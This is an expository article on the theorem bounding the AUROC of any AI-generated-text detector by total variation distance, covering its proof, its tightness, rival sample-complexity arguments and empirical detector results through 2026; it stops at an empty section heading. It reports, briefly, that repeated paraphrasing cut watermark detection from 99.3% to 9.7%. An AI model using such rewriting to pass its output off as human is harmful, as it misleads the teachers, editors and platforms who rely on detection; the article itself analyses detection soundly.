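# The total variation bound on detecting AI-generated text, and the dispute over it

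## What the bound says and how it is proved

AI-text detection is the task of deciding whether a person or a language model wrote a given text. Some detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine text. Others need no training and measure the probability a language model assigns to the words. Watermark detectors look for a hidden statistical pattern that the model's developer planted in its output, and retrieval detectors search a database of the model's past output.

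In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested all four kinds of detector against paraphrasing software. In one experiment, repeated paraphrasing cut the share of watermarked passages that a detector caught from 99.3% to 9.7%. The paper also contains a short theorem, which became more disputed than the experiments. It sets an upper limit on the score of every possible detector, and that limit depends only on how far apart human and machine writing are.

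### Two sources and a detector

Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes the problem as two lotteries, or probability distributions, over all possible essays. The human distribution H gives each essay the probability that a given writer or population of writers produces it. The machine distribution M gives each essay the probability that a given model, prompted and sampled in a given way, produces it. The detector receives an essay drawn from one of the two and has to say which one it came from.

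A detector here is a function that gives every text a score and labels the text AI-generated when the score reaches a threshold. At a given threshold, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of AI-generated texts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

A toy world with only four texts makes the definitions concrete.

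| Text | Probability under H | Probability under M | M divided by H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 |

A detector that flags only D has a TPR of 40% and an FPR of 10%. If it also flags C, the rates become 70% and 30%, and with B they become 90% and 60%. Plotting TPR against FPR for each threshold and joining the points gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the bottom left corner of a unit square to the top right. A detector can reach the straight segments between the points by randomly flagging borderline texts some of the time.

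The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. In the toy world it is 0.75. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, written for medical tests, gives the usual interpretation of the area as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased subject ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. For text detection, it is the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, with ties counting half.

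The total variation distance between H and M, written t below, is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of texts. In the toy world, the set containing C and D has probability 0.7 under M and 0.3 under H, a difference of 0.4. Adding B or dropping C shrinks the difference, so t = 0.4. Schnell computes the same quantity from the overlap, by adding up the smaller of the two probabilities for each text (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6) and subtracting the total from 1. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no text in common.

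### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Sadasivan and colleagues holds for any detector and any pair of distributions:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + t − t²/2

The proof needs only the definition of t and some school geometry. Fix a threshold, and let S be the set of all texts that score at or above it. The probability of S under M is the TPR, and its probability under H is the FPR. By definition, the two distributions never differ by more than t on any set of texts, so

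TPR − FPR ≤ t

at that threshold. Nothing in this step depends on how the detector arrived at S, so the inequality holds at every threshold of every detector. Since the TPR is a share and cannot exceed 1,

TPR ≤ min(FPR + t, 1).

On the ROC plot the right-hand side is a kind of roof. It starts at height t on the left edge, climbs at 45 degrees until it touches the top of the square at FPR = 1 − t, and runs flat from there. Every ROC curve lies on or below the roof, so the area under the curve is at most the area under the roof. The part of the unit square above the roof is a right-angled triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − t, and its area is (1 − t)²/2. Therefore

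AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − t)²/2 = 1/2 + t − t²/2.

In the toy world the ceiling is 0.82, and the best detector reaches 0.75.

Other writers stop at the first inequality, which contains most of the result. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) states the theorem as a limit on a detector's power, the statistician's word for TPR, which can exceed its false positive rate by at most t. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) derives from the same definition that balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of human and machine texts that a detector classifies correctly, is at most 1/2 + t/2. Schnell gives the corresponding minimum error rate, which is (1 − t)/2 when the two sources are equally likely, and calls this identity standard in statistical decision theory.

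Sadasivan and colleagues call the theorem "not a surprising result" and claim only to be the first, to their knowledge, to link the trade-off to AI-generated content. They cite similar earlier work, including *The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds*, in which Tafaghodi Khajavi and Kuh (2016) judged simplified statistical models by how well an ideal test could tell them from the original. If a simplified model matches the original exactly, the best ROC curve is the diagonal, which means the test does no better than chance.

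Even the form of the bound is older than modern language models. Shapiro (1999), in *Bounds on the area under the ROC curve*, derived upper and lower bounds on the area under the ROC curve for tests between two hypotheses. *Lower Bounds on Information Requirements for Causal Network Inference* (2021) quotes his upper bound as 1 − (1 − √(1 − ρ²))²/2. Here ρ is another measure of overlap, calculated by multiplying the two probabilities of each outcome, taking the square root and adding up the results. The quantity √(1 − ρ²) is never smaller than t, and replacing it with t gives 1 − (1 − t)²/2.

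The proof drew a technical objection because it counts every function as a detector, including functions that no computer could evaluate in a reasonable time. Language models choose their words with a pseudorandom number generator, a program that turns a short seed into a long string of random-looking numbers. According to Sadasivan and colleagues, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who work on watermarks, argue that such a generator can lead the model to only a limited collection of texts. Because a person is extremely unlikely to write a text that exactly matches one of them, the argument goes, the true t is almost 1 and the ceiling rules nothing out.

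Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector could exploit this only by recognising the generator's output, which is infeasible for a good generator with an unknown seed. They redefine the distance to count only sets of texts that a program can recognise in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The same proof then gives the same ceiling, with t measured as if the model used true randomness, plus a correction too small to matter. This answers the objection for ordinary detectors but not for someone who knows the seed, since, as they acknowledge, the seed would make the samples predictable.

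### What the ceiling permits

For several values of t, the table gives the ceiling, the highest TPR any detector could have at an FPR of 1%, and the best possible accuracy on an even mix of human and machine texts.

| t | AUROC ceiling | Highest possible TPR at 1% FPR | Best accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% | 75% |
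| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% | 94.5% |

Sadasivan and colleagues conclude from their graph that an AUROC above 0.9 requires t above 0.5; solving the formula gives a threshold of about 0.55. At t = 0.55, even a detector with an AUROC of about 0.9 could catch at most 56% of machine texts if it wrongly flagged 1% of human ones.

The last row of the table comes from the paper's plagiarism example, for which the group suggests that a reliable detector should have a TPR above 90% and an FPR below 1%. By the first inequality of the proof, t must then be at least 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89, so human and machine writing may overlap by no more than 11%. At that distance the AUROC ceiling is about 0.994. Almost the whole scale from 0.5 to 1 therefore covers detectors that fail the plagiarism standard, which makes AUROC a poor guide to whether a detector is fit to support an accusation.

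Meeting the requirement on t also doesn't guarantee a useful detector. Suppose a model always writes in one formulaic style, people write in that style 11% of the time, and human and machine texts in that style are indistinguishable. Then t is 0.89 and the best AUROC is 0.945. A detector that flags every formulaic text catches all the machine text but also flags 11% of the human text. To lower the FPR to 1%, it must flag only one in eleven formulaic texts, chosen at random, which reduces its TPR to about 9%.

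Low false positive rates matter most where machine text is rare. Schnell gives the example of 10,000 essays, 1% of them AI-generated, and a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%. The detector flags 95 AI-generated essays and 495 human ones, so only about 16% of the flagged essays are AI-generated. Even this detector is possible only if the total variation distance t is at least 0.90.

### How near the best detector comes to the ceiling

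An upper bound can be correct and still be far above what any detector can achieve. Comparing the bound with the best possible detector, the likelihood-ratio test, shows how large the gap is. This test ranks texts by how much more probable they are under M than under H, which is the last column of the four-text table. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other detector has a higher TPR at any given FPR.

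The likelihood-ratio test always attains the bound at some threshold. The version that flags exactly the texts at least as probable under M as under H achieves TPR − FPR = t, because any other set of flagged texts gives a smaller difference or ties. The textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) states the result as a lower bound on the sum of the two error rates, with equality for this test. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) proves it for every pair H and M. That paper is the main reply to the Maryland paper and also comes from Maryland.

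A detector can reach the limit on TPR at one point and still fall short of the AUROC bound, because AUROC depends on the whole ROC curve. Sadasivan and colleagues show that the AUROC bound is tight in a limited sense, by constructing one particular M that reaches it for a given H. Their M places a total probability of t on texts that no human writes. It matches H exactly on the rarer human texts, which make up 1 − t of human writing, and gives zero probability to the most common human texts, which make up the rest. A detector that ranks texts by their rarity in human writing first flags the machine-only texts without any false positives. Its TPR and FPR then rise at the same rate until TPR reaches 1, before the detector flags any of the human-only texts, so its ROC curve follows the limit along its whole length.

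This language model is odd because it never writes what people write most often. The oddity is partly unavoidable, because a curve that follows the roof has a vertical piece, a piece at 45 degrees and a flat piece, so every text must be impossible for humans, equally probable under both sources, or impossible for the model. Real models rarely fit that description. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard formula for turning a model's internal scores into word probabilities, which makes every word's probability greater than zero. A model that samples directly from those probabilities can produce any text within its length limit, so for any t above 0 the best detector stays strictly below the ceiling.

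There is a floor as well. Liu (2021), in *Estimating the Arc Length of the Optimal ROC Curve*, notes that the slope of the best ROC curve at each point equals the likelihood ratio of the texts at the threshold. As the threshold falls the ratio falls, so the curve gets flatter from left to right; it is concave. A concave curve lies on or above any straight line between two of its points. The best curve passes through the two corners of the square and through a point at height t above the diagonal, so it lies on or above the two line segments that join them. The area under those segments is 1/2 + t/2, wherever along the diagonal the point happens to be. For the best detector, then,

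1/2 + t/2 ≤ best AUROC ≤ 1/2 + t − t²/2.

The area under the best detector's ROC curve can be at either end of the range. When t = 0.1, for example, it is 0.55, the bottom, if human and machine texts differ only in one word, which appears in 50% of human texts and 60% of machine texts. The best detector then flags the texts that contain the word, and its ROC curve has a single corner, at an FPR of 0.5 and a TPR of 0.6.

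Now suppose that one in ten machine texts is of a kind no person writes, one in ten human texts is of a kind the model never writes, and the two sources produce every other text with equal probability. The distance t is again 0.1, but the best AUROC is 0.595, the highest value the bound allows. The practical difference between the two cases is larger than the difference in AUROC. At an FPR of 1%, the best detector catches 1.2% of machine texts in the first case and 11% in the second.

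The best AUROC therefore depends on more than total variation distance. That distance does determine the best accuracy on an even mix, which is 55% in both cases. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) makes the same link to accuracy in general terms, pairing total variation with 0–1 loss, which counts wrong verdicts.

Chakraborty and colleagues overlook this gap. They correctly prove that the likelihood-ratio test's ROC curve touches its upper bound for every pair of distributions, but they then treat the AUROC bound as an equality and say that the best detector has an AUROC of 0.6 whenever t = 0.1. The one-word example is a counterexample. The error does little harm to their wider argument, which concerns t approaching 1, because the lower and upper bounds on the best detector's AUROC both approach 1 there.

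One also cannot tell from a detector's ROC curve how much room for improvement remains. *Optimal ROC Curves from Score Variable Threshold Tests* (2020) proves that a strictly concave curve is the best obtainable from the score that generated it. But the detector may discard useful evidence when it computes that score from the text, so a different way of scoring the text could give a higher curve.

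### From a ceiling to a forecast

In their survey of the field, Ghosal and colleagues present Theorem 1 as an "impossibility result". In the 2025 journal version, Sadasivan and colleagues describe it more modestly as a theoretical framework. Predicting that detectors will fail requires premises beyond the inequality, which also holds at t = 0.95, where it allows excellent detectors.

The most obvious assumption is that t shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues state this as an assumption and offer some experiments in support. Others give it less attention. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025), for example, starts from the same limit, takes convergence on human text to be the goal of training, and concludes that detection is "a transient phenomenon".

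The forecast also assumes that the detector has a single passage to judge. Chakraborty and colleagues dispute this for cases such as a suspected bot account, where an investigator can collect many posts and even a small t may be enough to detect AI text.

Finally, H and M have to fit the case at hand. The theorem applies to any two distributions, so H could be one student's essays or all published English, and t can be large for one choice and small for another. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* points out that the theorem takes the human distribution as known, but when a detector receives a single essay, the writer's distribution is unknown.

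## Whether better models write text closer to human text

The forecast that detection will fail depends on the total variation distance t shrinking as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues have become more cautious about this forecast. In their March 2023 abstract, they wrote that once a language model is "sufficiently good", the strongest possible detector "can only perform marginally better" than guessing. In June 2023 they changed "can only" to "may only". The abstract of the 2025 journal version refers to challenges rather than impossibility.

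The 2023 sentence follows from the theorem if a "sufficiently good" model is one whose output is statistically close to human writing, but then it isn't a prediction about real models. If "sufficiently good" instead means that people find the model more capable or more useful, the sentence is an empirical claim that could be false.

### The Maryland measurements

Nobody can compute t for real essays, because nobody knows the probability that people would write a given essay. The Maryland group therefore worked with simplified text.

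One experiment used single-layer LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, trained on synthetic three-token text (a token is a word or part of a word). Such text has few enough possibilities that t could be computed exactly, and t fell as the networks grew. This shows that a larger network can imitate a source more closely when it is trained only to imitate that source and is tested against the same source.

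The other experiment used real text. The researchers compared the output of four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, with WebText, the kind of web writing it learned from. They merged all tokens into five groups to limit the number of possible sequences. The larger the model, the smaller the distance between its merged sequences and those from WebText.

Merging can hide differences between the two sources but never create them, because every set of merged sequences corresponds to a set of original texts. The merged distance is therefore at most the true t. In the previous section's four-text world, where t = 0.4, if an analyst merges A with D and B with C, both sources give each pair a probability of 0.5, and the merged distance is 0.

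The merged distance can fall while the true distance rises. Suppose an earlier model had written A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Its true and merged distances from the human source are both 0.1. Replacing it with the model in the table lowers the merged distance to 0 but raises the true distance to 0.4. Nothing suggests that GPT-2 behaved this way, but the estimates could have fallen even if it had.

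The June 2023 version also contains estimates for models of the GPT-3 series. All these models are old, and GPT-2 only continues text. Most of the machine-written prose that worries teachers and editors now comes from chat assistants, which are trained further.

### What pretraining guarantees

There is a theoretical reason to expect t to fall. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of mostly human text. Its average loss equals the text's inherent unpredictability plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from H to M. This divergence is the average, over human texts, of the logarithm of the ratio of H's probability to M's. A lower loss on the same text therefore means a lower KL divergence.

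Pinsker's inequality connects this divergence to total variation:

t ≤ √(KL/2)

In the four-text world, the KL divergence is about 0.46 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the inequality gives t ≤ 0.48, not far above the true value of 0.4. If pretraining drove the divergence to zero, t would go to zero too.

The guarantee is very hard to obtain for texts of realistic length, because the divergence of a passage is the sum of the average divergences at each token. To guarantee t below 0.2, the total must be under 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 nats, or less than about 0.0003 nats per token over a 300-token passage. Even guaranteeing t below 0.89, the point at which the Maryland group's plagiarism standard becomes unattainable, requires less than about 0.005 nats per token. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 3 nats and the inequality gives t ≤ 1.22, which is uninformative because t can never exceed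 1.

t can be small even without a guarantee that it is. Suppose a model never produces certain texts that make up 1% of human writing, and otherwise writes everything in human proportions. Its KL divergence is infinite, but t is only 0.01. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026), a paper on measuring how far apart two language models are, uses total variation rather than KL partly because KL can be unbounded. Its method needs query access to both distributions, which no one has for human writing.

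Even with perfect pretraining, M could differ from the distribution of human text, because it also depends on how the user samples from the model. Sampling divides the model's raw scores by a setting called temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a low temperature favours the most likely tokens. At temperatures near zero, the model always picks the most likely token. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees*, prove that machine text then scores at least as high on average as human text on Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that measures how probable each token is under the model.

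Suppose a model in the four-text world has learned H exactly and chooses each text in a single step. At a temperature of 1, it reproduces H and t is 0. At 0.5, it writes A 53% of the time instead of 40%, and t rises to 0.13. Near zero, it writes only A, and t is 0.6.

### Training after pretraining

Developers turn a pretrained "base" model into an assistant through post-training, which uses example answers and human or automated ratings. Post-training no longer aims to predict what a person would have written. Raters may prefer polished, orderly prose that few people write, so post-training can make a model more useful while making its writing less like most people's.

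Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, tested this with open-weight models available in both base and post-trained versions. They had each version continue the openings of human-written abstracts, stories, opinion pieces, college essays and news articles, and kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human original.

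Their first measure was the average length of the word sequences in a continuation that also occur in a large collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing, these sequences were longest in human continuations, shorter in those from base models, and shortest in those from post-trained models. Their second measure was how often AI detectors flagged a continuation. The commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero flagged 98.5% and 84.5% of the post-trained models' continuations, and 9.2% and 2.9% of the base models'.

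However, the post-trained models received prompts in their usual chat format, while the base models received raw text. When the researchers gave both models in three of the pairs the same raw text, post-training still raised the detection rate by 31 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B, 51 for Llama-3.1-8B and 90 for Gemma-2-9B. Prompt format explains part of the gap but not most of it, at least for Gemma.

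These figures show that base and post-trained models write very differently, but they are weaker evidence that base models write like people. A detector trained mostly on text from chat assistants could miss base-model text that differs from human text just as much in other ways. The overlap measure supports the idea that base models are closer to human text, because it doesn't depend on any detector, but it has no fixed relation to t.

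Some support comes from *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), which compares human and machine text along six dimensions of style. The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing overall. The much older base model davinci-002 did well on a dimension where most other models failed, although its texts still differed significantly from human ones on three others. The study suggests that davinci-002 did well because it had no post-training and because its training data was free of earlier models' output. If the training data did help, pretraining itself may now be making some models write less like people, as machine text accumulates in the data.

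The direction of the change also varies by developer. In a small test in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base Llama 3.1 8B used about 0.5 em dashes per 1,000 words (four in some 8,000 words) and the post-trained version used none, while an OpenAI model used 14 per 1,000. A developer could presumably train a model to sound more human, and the present gap may be due more to what developers have chosen to reward than to any limit on what models can do.

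The post-trained models' text was less like human text than the base models' and easier to detect, but it was rated higher for quality. Anand and colleagues had another language model compare the continuations, and it rated the post-trained ones above the base ones in about 94% of comparisons for fluency and 97% for relevance.

### Detectors as a measure of distance

Detector tests give more direct evidence about t than any of this. The first step of the theorem's proof was TPR − FPR ≤ t, so t is at least the difference between any detector's measured TPR and FPR, for the texts in the test and up to sampling error. This holds regardless of how the detector works. If a detector catches 95% of machine texts and flags 2% of human ones, t is at least 0.93.

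The inference runs in one direction only. A detector that fails may be a bad detector.

For *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 in six genres: news, blogs, Amazon reviews, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. Four models then wrote a counterpart to each passage, with instructions to keep its substance and structure but not its wording. Jabarian and Imas ran the human and AI passages through three commercial detectors and an open-source one based on RoBERTa, an older language model, and trained on GPT-2 output.

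The table converts their error rates into lower bounds on t, using the same threshold of 0.5 for every detector.

| Model that wrote the text | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

All the figures in a row are for the same texts, so only the largest matters. For Claude Opus 4, t was at least 0.98. The RoBERTa detector flagged 95% of the human passages and nearly all the machine ones, so someone who had only that detector might have concluded that the two kinds of writing had become almost indistinguishable.

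Half of the human passages came from novels published before 2000, some so old or so badly formatted that they contain no full stops. A detector could exploit these oddities, which would make t larger than it is for contemporary prose. The results don't depend on the novels, though. In each of the six genres, with thresholds fitted to that genre, Pangram wrongly flagged less than 1% of human passages and missed at most 2% of any model's passages. RoBERTa's false positive rate ranged from 31% for Amazon reviews to 78% for news.

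Short passages were harder to classify, but Pangram still made few errors on Amazon reviews of under 50 words. It flagged 1.9% of the human reviews and missed at most 1.5% of any model's, which puts t at about 0.97 or more. GPTZero missed up to 13%. Pangram did worst on very short news items by Claude Opus 4, missing 22% of them, but there were probably only nine such items, judging by the percentages. Paraphrasing and other rewriting can lower detection rates considerably, and much more for some detectors than for others.

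### Tests on the models of 2026

If t were falling quickly, the lower bounds from good detectors should eventually fall too. They have not fallen for whole texts that a model wrote from an ordinary prompt. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of the pages that AI search engines cite, Pangram and GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 texts from recent frontier models. With samples of that size, the true error rates could plausibly be as high as about 1.5% for human texts and 1.5% for model texts, so the test supports a t of roughly 0.97 or higher.

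*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) reported a much larger test, on 36,427 documents pooled from 24 public datasets. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only a written instruction, each caught 97% of the fully AI-written documents. Of 9,687 English documents written by humans, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. So t is at least about 0.97 for this collection.

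One of the researchers works at Pangram Labs. The detectors could have seen some of the public datasets in training, so the researchers also tested them on 200 stories newer than the detectors' training data, and accuracy fell by at most 3.4%. The documents average 751 words, so the study provides little evidence about short texts.

Another result in the same paper bears on t without using any human text. The group had 34 models write stories, news articles and op-eds from shared prompts, then asked other models to name the company behind each text. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The total variation distance between any two of these companies' outputs must therefore be close to 1.

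Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so two distributions within 0.1 of H are within 0.2 of each other. If two companies' outputs are almost 1 apart, they cannot both be closer than about 0.5 to the same human distribution. The output of at most one of the three companies could therefore be that close to H, whichever human writers H represents. A bound of 0.5 is much weaker than 0.97, but the better models are clearly not all converging on one human way of writing.

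The evidence is less one-sided for text that a person wrote and a model then edited. Desai and colleagues included human documents that a model had rewritten or polished, and the leading closed models classified only 77% to 81% of a sample of these as AI-written. Part of the shortfall arises because the benchmarks label a document as AI prose however light the edit, and in one dataset the lightest version changes a median of 2% of the words. When a model leaves nearly all of a person's sentences unchanged, the result is close to human text, so t should be smaller.

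Mathematical writing may be another exception. *SnapJudge* (2026), a study of detection in maths-heavy scientific text, used proofs and prose that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote based on papers from 2021. Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of the passages as AI or mixed. At a threshold with a 0.005% false positive rate, the study's own detectors also did clearly worse on text from these two models than on text from others.

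Perhaps t is lower here, because a proof leaves a writer little choice of words. But the detectors may not yet have been trained on text from the new models, in which case the low detection rates are not evidence about t. The researchers acted on the second possibility and added about 1,150 passages by the two models to their training data. Only a successful detector could settle the question, by showing that the difference was there all along.

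Some field data cannot show whether better models write text closer to human text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram flagged very few essays from before the release of ChatGPT. But the researchers could not tell which later applicants had used AI, so they could not measure a true positive rate. A low false positive rate alone puts no lower limit on t, because a detector that never flags anything also has one.

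## How many samples detection needs

A small t limits what a detector can learn from one text, but Chakraborty and colleagues consider a suspected bot account, which has many posts. The theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues also applies to distributions over collections of n posts. The distance between those distributions, written tₙ here, then sets the ceiling.

If the account draws each post independently from the same distribution and t is above 0, tₙ tends to 1 as n grows, and so does the AUROC ceiling. The gap 1 − tₙ shrinks roughly as e^(−Cn), where C, the Chernoff information, is a constant that depends on H and M.

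### The proof by counting

Let A be the set of texts on which H and M differ most, with probability p under H and p + t under M. The proof uses a detector that counts how many of the n texts fall in A and flags the collection if their share is at least p + t/2, halfway between the two expected shares. The detector errs only if the share differs from its expected value by t/2 or more. The Chernoff bound limits how often an average of independent observations is off by that much, and here the probability is at most e^(−nt²/2) for either source. TPR − FPR is therefore at least 1 − 2e^(−nt²/2), and so is tₙ.

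In the four-text world, A contains C and D, and t = 0.4. Among 50 texts, a human source produces 15 Cs and Ds on average, and the model produces 35. A detector that flags every collection with at least 25 Cs and Ds wrongly flags at most 1.8% of human collections and misses at most 1.8% of machine ones. With a single text, both error rates were 30%.

From this, Chakraborty and colleagues derive a theorem that an AUROC of a requires Ω((1/t²) log(1/(1 − a))) samples. Ω marks a lower bound, so the theorem as written rules out reaching that AUROC with fewer samples. Their proof instead shows that a number of this order is sufficient. For some pairs of distributions, far fewer samples are enough.

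The other correction concerns the step from tₙ to AUROC, where the paper again treats the ceiling as the best detector's actual score. That gives

n ≥ (1/t²) ln(2/(1 − a)),

or about 530 samples for t = 0.1 and an AUROC of 0.99. The best detector is guaranteed only 1/2 + tₙ/2, which gives

n ≥ (2/t²) ln(1/(1 − a)),

or about 921. The dependence on t is the same, so the paper's conclusion survives with a larger constant. Both figures are cautious. If the only difference is a word that appears in 60% of machine texts and 50% of human ones, about 265 samples are enough.

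Ghosal and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the original paper, write in their survey that the required number of samples grows exponentially as the two distributions overlap more. Under the formula, the number grows much more slowly, increasing fourfold when t is halved.

### Why t does not fix the number

The table shows how many samples suffice for a TPR of at least 90% in three cases, all with t = 0.1.

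| Difference between the sources | FPR at most 1% | FPR at most 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten machine texts is of a kind no person writes | 22 | 22 |
| One in ten human texts is of a kind the model never writes | 44 | 88 |
| A feature appears in 60% of machine texts and 50% of human texts | about 320 | about 620 |

In the top row, the model otherwise writes exactly as people do. The detector flags any collection that contains at least one machine-only text, so it never flags a human collection. It misses a machine collection only if all n texts are ordinary, which has probability 0.9ⁿ and falls below 10% at n = 22. A stricter limit on false positives doesn't increase the number of samples needed, because this detector produces none.

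In the middle row, the detector flags collections that contain no text of the kind only humans write. It catches every machine collection, but its false positive rate is now 0.9ⁿ, so lowering that rate takes more samples. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) uses the same kind of example to show that swapping the two distributions can change the number of samples needed when one type of error matters more than the other.

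The bottom row is the hard case because a single text provides little evidence. The detector has to count how many of about 320 texts contain the feature and flag the collection if slightly more than 180 do.

A pair of distributions with t = 0.1 needs at least 21 samples to meet the 1% standard, because tₙ must reach 0.89 and is at most 1 − (1 − t)ⁿ. About 670 samples are enough for any such pair, by the Chernoff argument with the threshold moved to favour a low FPR. Between these limits, the number needed depends on how the two distributions differ.

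Statisticians therefore use the Hellinger distance for this purpose. Total variation doesn't "tensorise", as *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) puts it, meaning that no formula gives tₙ from t and n alone. The Hellinger distance does have such a formula. The squared distance is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the overlap measure in Shapiro's bound, and for n independent samples ρ becomes ρⁿ. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2022), in *Communication-constrained hypothesis testing*, give the standard result that, for fixed error rates, the required number of samples is of order one over the squared Hellinger distance. The squared distance lies between t² and 2t. It is about 0.10 in the table's top row and 0.01 in the bottom row, so the required number can be of order 1/t, 1/t² or anything between.

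The counting detector in the proof can use many more samples than necessary. Suppose the model writes three kinds of text with probabilities 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55, while people write them with probabilities 0, 0.5 and 0.5. The set A consists of the first and last kinds, which make up 60% of machine text and 50% of human text, so counting takes about 320 samples. A detector that looks only for the kind people never write needs 45. Pensia and colleagues use an example of this form to show that the number of samples counting requires can be as large as the square of the smallest possible number, up to a constant factor.

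### The experiments of 2023

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their argument on text from several models. For the main experiments, they took 500 passages from news and Wikipedia datasets and used GPT-2 to generate a counterpart to each from its first 50 tokens. They compared the two sets by their n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. As the runs lengthened from one word to six, their estimate of the best possible AUROC rose from 58% to 97%.

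Some increase is expected, because a six-word run contains every shorter run within it, so the true distance cannot fall as runs get longer. But the estimate would probably have risen steeply even if GPT-2 had written exactly like the human authors. Most six-word runs occur only once in a collection of this size, so two collections from the same source share few of them and look almost completely different. For example, if two people each draw 1,000 items at random from the same list of a million, they will share about one item, and comparing their samples directly gives a distance of about 0.999, although the true distance is 0. Comparing one half of the human passages with the other would show how much of the rise from 58% to 97% comes from this sampling effect. Sadasivan and colleagues call estimating total variation from finite samples "a challenging problem" and merged tokens to avoid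 it.

In another experiment, the AUROC of a simple word-count classifier rose from 73% to 97% when it was given two texts from the same source instead of one. A second independent text can't explain all of that rise if 73% was the best possible score on one text. In that case, t could be at most 0.46, since the best AUROC is at least 1/2 + t/2. The total variation distance for two texts would then be at most 1 − 0.54² = 0.71, and the highest possible AUROC about 95.7%. So either the one-text classifier missed evidence, or something else in the comparison favoured the pairs.

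Existing detectors also improved with length, from an AUROC of around 50% on the shortest sequences to around 90% on the longest. Paraphrasing the machine text with a small program called Parrot cut performance by about 15%, but longer passages remained easier to classify. These results support the general claim that more text helps, but they are little evidence of how much text a detector needs for a current model, or after the stronger, repeated paraphrasing that Sadasivan and colleagues used.

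### One essay, many sentences

Sadasivan and colleagues reply in an appendix that independent samples are often unavailable. A teacher cannot reasonably ask a student to write several essays for one assignment. The sentences within an essay are correlated, so they don't count as independent samples. And a person may write or edit some of what a bot account posts.

The reply is correct for the student, because with one essay n is 1 and the original ceiling applies. A school could add the student's earlier essays to the collection, but they would dilute the evidence if the student used AI only for the latest one.

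Chakraborty and colleagues had tried to deal with correlated sentences in a second theorem. They divide the text into independent blocks, such as topics. Within a block, the expected value of each new sample is w times the mean of the block's earlier samples plus (1 − w) times the overall mean. This theorem requires more samples than their first theorem, and the excess grows with w and block size.

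Under the theorem, detection is possible for any t above 0, but the lemma behind it requires weak dependence. The sum of w × (block size − 1) over all blocks must be less than nt/2. With blocks of ten sentences and t = 0.1, w must be below about 0.056. Adding more blocks doesn't help, because both sides of the condition grow in proportion to n.

If the text has many independent blocks, a detector can treat each block as one sample. The distance between human and machine blocks is at least t, so the original theorem still applies, with the number of blocks as the number of samples. But an essay by one writer on one subject may be a single block, which would give the detector only one sample.

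How much correlation matters depends on whether it fades with distance. Suppose any two sentences in a document, however far apart, have a correlation of 0.05 in whether they contain the feature from the table's bottom row. Then counting the feature in a document of any length gives no more information than counting it in 20 independent sentences, and detection needs about 320.

Correlation that fades with distance between tokens increases the required length much less. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, simulated token scores in which neighbours had a correlation of 0.3 and more distant tokens had less. Each token was worth about 0.54 of an independent one, regardless of the length of the text, so the required length rises by a constant factor of a little under two.

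### Mixed accounts and edited text

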